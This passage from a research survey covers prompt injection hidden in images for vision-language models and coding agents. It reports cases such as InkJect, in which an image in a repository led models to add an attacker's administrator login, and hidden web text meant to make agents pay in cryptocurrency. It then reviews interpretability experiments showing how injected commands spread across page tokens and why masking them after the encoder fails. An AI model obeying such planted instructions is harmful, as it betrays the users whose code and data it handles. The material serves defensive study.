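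Later demonstrations targeted agents with more access. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) reports extracting user data from several products, including Google's Gemini CLI, using text that became visible only after the software shrank the picture. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes how academic researchers got a coding agent to follow instructions stored in an image file.

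On 1 July 2026, the Israeli security company DeepKeep (2026) announced a vulnerability it calls InkJect. The attacker places an image containing hidden instructions in a public code repository, and a model reads it while working on a task that refers to the repository. In the one test the press release describes, a developer asked for a basic information page, and the model also added a login system with an administrator account for the attacker. DeepKeep says the attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 and on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.2, and that it informed both companies.

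The release says that success rates varied between models but doesn't give the rates or the number of trials. DeepKeep's chief technology officer says that the models would have flagged and refused the same kind of attack if it had been sent as text. Matched comparisons of typed and rendered commands usually show the opposite. The claim could still be true of particular attacks, especially if a filter checks the text before the model sees it, but without success rates for both versions we can't tell how often. DeepKeep sells protection against such attacks. It also claims that academics have devoted little more than one paper to the subject, which is wrong.

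### Attacks outside the laboratory

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker causing harm through words in a picture. The known injections on the web are in typed text. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises searches by Google and the security company Forcepoint, which found pranks, attempts to manipulate search results and instructions for fraudulent payments. Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that another security company, Zscaler, found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency.

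Many of these attackers hide their text from people by shrinking it to a single pixel, making it nearly transparent or putting it in the page's code. These tricks suit agents that read the code, but an agent working only from screenshots could hardly read a one-pixel letter and wouldn't receive a comment in the code at all. So the attackers found so far seem to target mostly software that reads typed text.

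The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody is trying attacks through images. Forcepoint's search flagged typical attack phrases, and that kind of search would miss the same phrases in a photograph. Google's search left out social media, where people post many pictures.

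## Measurements inside the model

The experiments described so far changed a model's input and recorded what it did. If a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public, researchers can also change the model's calculations partway through.

Qwen3-VL-8B, like other language models, works in layers, of which it has 36. Each token has a state, a list of a few thousand numbers, which every layer updates. Information passes between tokens through attention, in which each token takes in a weighted mixture from itself and earlier tokens. The model computes the first word of its reply from the state of the last token in the prompt, so anything that affects that word has to reach that token.

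In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect. They copy some of the states from the first run (the donor) into the same layer of the second (the recipient) and let the second run finish. If the recipient now behaves like the donor, the copied states carried the information that caused the difference. Attention blocking sets the attention weights for chosen tokens to zero, so that the rest of the model can't take information from them. If the behaviour continues, the information must have arrived some other way.

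### Turning a description into a command

For *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels*, the Beihang team took 131 documents and made two versions of each, one with a planted command and one with a neutral description of it. They ran Qwen on the neutral version and, at the positions of the description, added the difference between the two states:

δ = h_command − h_neutral

Here h is the state at those positions in a given layer. Adding δ gives those tokens the state they would have had if the document had contained the command. The rest of the input stayed the same, and Qwen then generated its answer as usual.

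With the patch, Qwen began to carry out all three operations (appending a marker, reformatting the answer and replacing the answer), which it never did on the neutral documents alone. This happened with both typed documents and page images, and at both layers tested (5 and 11). The team chose those layers beforehand using 60 other documents.

Two controls tested whether any large disturbance could have the same effect. One added a random change of the same size at the same positions, and the other added δ at unrelated positions later in the document. Neither made Qwen carry out any of the operations, so the effect depended on both the content of the change and its location. The effect was weaker in images than in text. In images, it was strongest for the replace command and weakest for the append command, as in the ordinary attacks.

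The team also subtracted δ from documents that did contain a command, and Qwen stopped obeying. This is weaker evidence than producing a specific behaviour, which random damage is very unlikely to do. Many kinds of damage can stop a behaviour, and for most of the image commands a random change also stopped Qwen from obeying.

### A command that spreads across the page

The researchers also tested whether patching could change the details of a command. They put two random codes and a command to use one of them in each of 48 documents. They then replaced the states at the command's positions with states from a run in which the command named the other code.

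With typed documents, Qwen switched to the new code, appending it in about 55% of trials, close to the rate for the original code in the comparison runs. With images, the format command still produced the original code in 59.38% of trials and never produced the new one. The append command had almost no success in images even before the swap, so its image results are uninformative here. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained on the states, could identify the code named in the image command in 98.44% of cases. The information was present at the command's positions, but Qwen's answer evidently didn't depend on that copy.

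Attention blocking showed why. The researchers cut off the command's positions in all 36 layers, both while Qwen processed the document and while it wrote its answer. The table gives the share of trials, in per cent, in which Qwen produced the right code in the requested form:

| Positions blocked | Append, text | Append, image | Format, text | Format, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.63 | 53.13 | 83.33 | 79.17 |
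| The same number elsewhere | 93.75 | 48.96 | 86.46 | 80.21 |
| The command's own positions | 0.00 | 46.88 | 0.00 | 76.04 |
| The whole page | – | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |

Blocking the command's positions stopped Qwen from following any typed commands but hardly affected commands in images, where the rate fell from 53.13% to 46.88%. The percentages are consistent with 96 trials per cell, so that drop would be six trials, compared with a drop of four from blocking unrelated positions. Qwen answered ordinary questions about as well under every block, so the blocking hadn't simply disabled the model.

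Blocking the whole page did stop the image commands, so other tokens on that page must have held a usable copy of them. The vision encoder must have made this copy, because it runs before the language model and the block applied from the language model's first layer.

The team checked this by keeping the command's positions blocked and replacing the visual features of the rest of the page with features from pages whose pixels were identical outside the command. With features from a page that had no command, Qwen carried out nothing. With features from a page whose command named the other code, every response was identical to the one Qwen gave for that other page. Since the surrounding pixels were the same, the encoder must have written the command, including its code, into tokens for other parts of the page.

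It isn't clear which tokens hold the copy. One possibility is the unusually large patch tokens described in *Beyond Semantics* (2026), which earlier work has linked to information about the whole image. Not all information in an image spreads this way. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in three models, the information needed to name or locate an object was mostly in the tokens inside the object's outline. The spread may be specific to text, to document pages or to Qwen3-VL.

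### Masking before the encoder or after it

If a defence finds suspicious text and masks it by discarding its visual tokens after the encoder has run, the command may survive in the tokens for the rest of the page. In the blocking test, Qwen still carried out about half of the append commands and three quarters of the format commands under nearly the same conditions.

Painting over the words before the encoder sees them should work much better, because it leaves nothing to spread. The results with features from a clean page support this, as does Ling and colleagues' earlier finding that masking all text in a vehicle's camera image gave the best protection.

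Software can also intervene at the encoder. *SpurLens* (2025) removes chosen patches from Qwen2-VL's input before its encoder processes them. *Cloak* (2026), a robotics method, keeps the patches but blocks attention to them in every encoder layer. Either technique should prevent a command from spreading, but the papers use them for other purposes and don't test attacks. Both would also need a way to locate the malicious text first.

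### Why text-only models seem to settle the matter late

Layers 5 and 11, from the Beihang patching experiment, are in the first third of Qwen. Work on typed attacks points to much later layers. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) told five text-only models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to act as a company's customer-service assistant. They sent 300 queries, some of which tried to make the model abandon that role. When a model complied with such an attempt, they reran the query and replaced the state of the prompt's last token with the average state from runs in which the model had resisted.

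In Qwen3-4B, which also has 36 layers, the replacement had little effect up to layer 18. At layer 24 it turned 91.7% of the compliant responses into resistant ones. In the other models, the effect peaked between 63% and 91% of the way through the layers. Random changes and average states from other kinds of runs had much smaller effects.

The two results are compatible because the teams patched different tokens. Wen and colleagues changed the last token, and changing it early does little if later layers can still read the attack from its own positions. The Beihang team changed the command's own positions before the rest of the model had finished reading them. Both results fit an account in which a command's effect starts at its own positions (or, in an image, across its page) and reaches the last token only in later layers.

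Wen and colleagues conclude that the compliance signal at layer 24 of Qwen3-4B had built up in earlier layers and was passing through, so the decision may not happen there, despite the paper's title. Each layer has an attention part and a second part that processes each token separately. Replacing the output of either part alone at layer 24 reversed only 21.4% of the compliant responses, while replacing the full state reversed 90.5%.

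The patch also worked less well on more natural attacks. On two public collections with varied phrasing, it reversed only about 12% of compliant responses. On 600 attacks inside retrieved documents, the closest case to a command in a page image, it did no better than a random vector. A smaller pilot with a cleaner set of donor states reached 95.5%, so the problem may be the averages rather than the theory. Changing a single token also had less effect in reasoning models and agents, whose behaviour may depend on many tokens they write along the way.

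### Where a newspaper's reputation takes effect

Liao and Cao used the same kind of patching to study trust in news outlets. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B pages with the same article and layout under different mastheads, and copied the last token's state from a *Daily Mail* page into a *National Enquirer* page. They measured how far the credibility score moved:

T = (patched score − recipient's score) / (donor's score − recipient's score)

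A T of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a T of 1 means that the *Enquirer* page got the *Daily Mail*'s score. T stayed near zero through about the first 60% of the model's 28 layers, then reached 0.37 at layer 19. The average scores were +1.48 for the *Daily Mail* and −4.59 for the *Enquirer*, so a T of 0.37 would move the *Enquirer* page to about −2.3. By layer 21 the answer had changed from "no" to "yes". InternVL3-8B, from a different model family, showed the same pattern at almost the same relative depth.

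A probe could separate respected from less respected outlets perfectly in every layer, including the first, where patching had no effect. But probes could also learn labels that the researchers had assigned to the outlets at random, with an average accuracy of 64%, so some of the success came from recognising names. Even when a probe finds real information in a layer, that information may not affect the model's answer.

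Liao and Cao also found a direction in the layer-20 states that corresponded to low credibility. Adding it to the states for respected outlets' pages reduced the gap between respected and less respected outlets by 41%, while the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to good sourcing. It also worked, though less strongly, on seven outlets they hadn't used to find it. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction in its judgement. Adding the direction was a less effective remedy than telling the model to ignore the outlet.

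Patching suggested that the masthead and the quality of the sourcing act through the same layers with about equal efficiency. If so, the masthead outweighs the sourcing because it changes the model's internal states more, not because it acts through a special route.

### Attention heads that carry written words

Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel and can pick out different things. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads responsible for the effect of misleading labels in five CLIP encoders. These encoders summarize an image in one token. In the first half of the layers, a probe on that token could rarely identify the word written in the picture. Its accuracy then rose sharply, to over 99% in the last layer, whereas information about the object built up gradually.

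The researchers added words to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and ranked the attention heads by how much of their attention went to that area. They then tried switching off the heads in that order and kept the changes that helped, stopping before accuracy on clean pictures fell by a full percentage point. This left at most 10.1% of the heads switched off. Accuracy on pictures with wrong labels rose by 17 to 22 points on one standard test set. When the researchers instead gradually turned the heads' attention away from the image, the attacks also weakened gradually.

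The same remedy does little in full VLMs. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) developed a different way to find such heads in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. Switching the heads off in seven VLMs improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words by only 0.01 to 1.73 points, whereas the method had gained 12 to 23 points on a set of photographs with misleading labels when used on CLIP alone. Hufe and colleagues had warned that this might happen, because VLMs use the other image tokens as well as any summary token. The spread of commands across a page fits that explanation. The small gain could also mean the search missed important heads, since it covered only the last fifth of each encoder's layers.

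*How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) reported that the language model inside a VLM has text-reading heads. In Qwen3-VL they are mostly in late layers, and *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) found that disabling the top 10% destroyed the model's ability to transcribe text. But with other prompts, the same heads attended to animals and objects, so disabling them would probably harm more than reading. Neither study connects these heads with whether the model obeys the text.

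### Why an attention map can't prove that a logo mattered

An attention map colours each part of an image by the weight a model gives it. If a model trusts a page and the map is brightest over the logo, it's tempting to conclude that the logo caused the trust. But the weight is only half of what a head does. Its output is

o = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where aⱼ is the attention weight on token j and vⱼ is the information the head takes from it. A logo token with a weight of 0.6 contributes almost nothing if its v is close to zero, or if later layers ignore what it adds. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, make a similar objection to *Dyslexify*'s ranking, which used attention weights without checking what the attended tokens encoded. In *Dyslexify*, though, the ranking only suggested candidates, and the evidence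 came from switching them off.

The token under the logo may also hold information from elsewhere on the page, since the encoder mixes patches. The choice of layer matters too. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) reports that tokens for irrelevant regions become active irregularly across all layers, so a map from a single layer can easily show a bright spot over an irrelevant region.

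Low attention to a command can also be misleading, because the model may still follow it. In the Beihang blocking experiment, the rest of the language model gave no attention to the command's positions, but Qwen still carried out nearly half of the append commands in images.

Yan and colleagues compared Qwen2-VL-7B's attention maps when it closed a pop-up with its maps when it made a mistake. The maps were almost identical until about layer 21 and differed most in layers 21 to 26. To reduce these mistakes, the researchers tried strengthening those layers by multiplying their weights by 1.1, but the model became worse at closing pop-ups.

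They then searched for a better range by trial and error. Strengthening layers 7 to 18, where the maps had barely differed, raised the share of pop-ups closed from 8.05% to 84.8%. Strengthening only the attention weights in those layers reduced the share from 8.05% to 0.95%, and strengthening only the other part of each layer reduced it to 0.47%.

Yan and colleagues still conclude that misdirected attention is a core weakness. Their results show that the middle layers affect how the model responds to pop-ups, but give little reason to single out attention. Even the attention-only test doesn't isolate where the model attends, because scaling the attention weights also changes how much information each head passes on. The best range differed between models, which makes it hard to say what the middle layers contribute.

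A map helps researchers decide what to test, but they need an ablation, such as Liao and Cao's change of masthead, to show that a logo matters. Patching can then help locate the effect in the model.

### What the internal evidence says about the four explanations

These methods need access to a model's weights, so all the results come from open models, none with more than 32 billion parameters. The patching and blocking results for commands in images come from Qwen3-VL-8B alone. That model is atypical, since it was the only one of the six studied that often obeyed the replace command in images. A model that resists such commands may process them differently.

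Legibility can't fully explain Qwen's behavior. The patches made it act on a command without changing the image, and the probe recovered the code from the image nearly every time. This conclusion applies to clear print on a page and may not hold for small or faint text.

The evidence also fits the idea that models carry over a habit of obeying typed commands, because a command and a description of it produce different states in both channels, and that difference can cause obedience. But the experiments copied states only within a channel. Copying states from a typed command into the model's processing of a page image would test more directly whether the two share a mechanism. Internal measurements don't clarify the role of instruction tuning either. Wen and colleagues found that tuning made models less likely to comply with attacks, while Zhang and colleagues found that it made four open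 models more likely to obey typed injections.

The spread across the page matters for the problem of unmarked authorship, because a system that labelled only the command's own tokens as untrusted would leave unlabelled copies in the rest of the page. But none of these experiments changed who seemed to have written a command in an image and then traced the effect.

Liao and Cao's results support the remaining explanation, that models learn to trust official-looking sources, at least for well-known news outlets. But they traced a judgement about credibility, and no one has yet tested whether a logo can act through the same layers to make a model follow an instruction.
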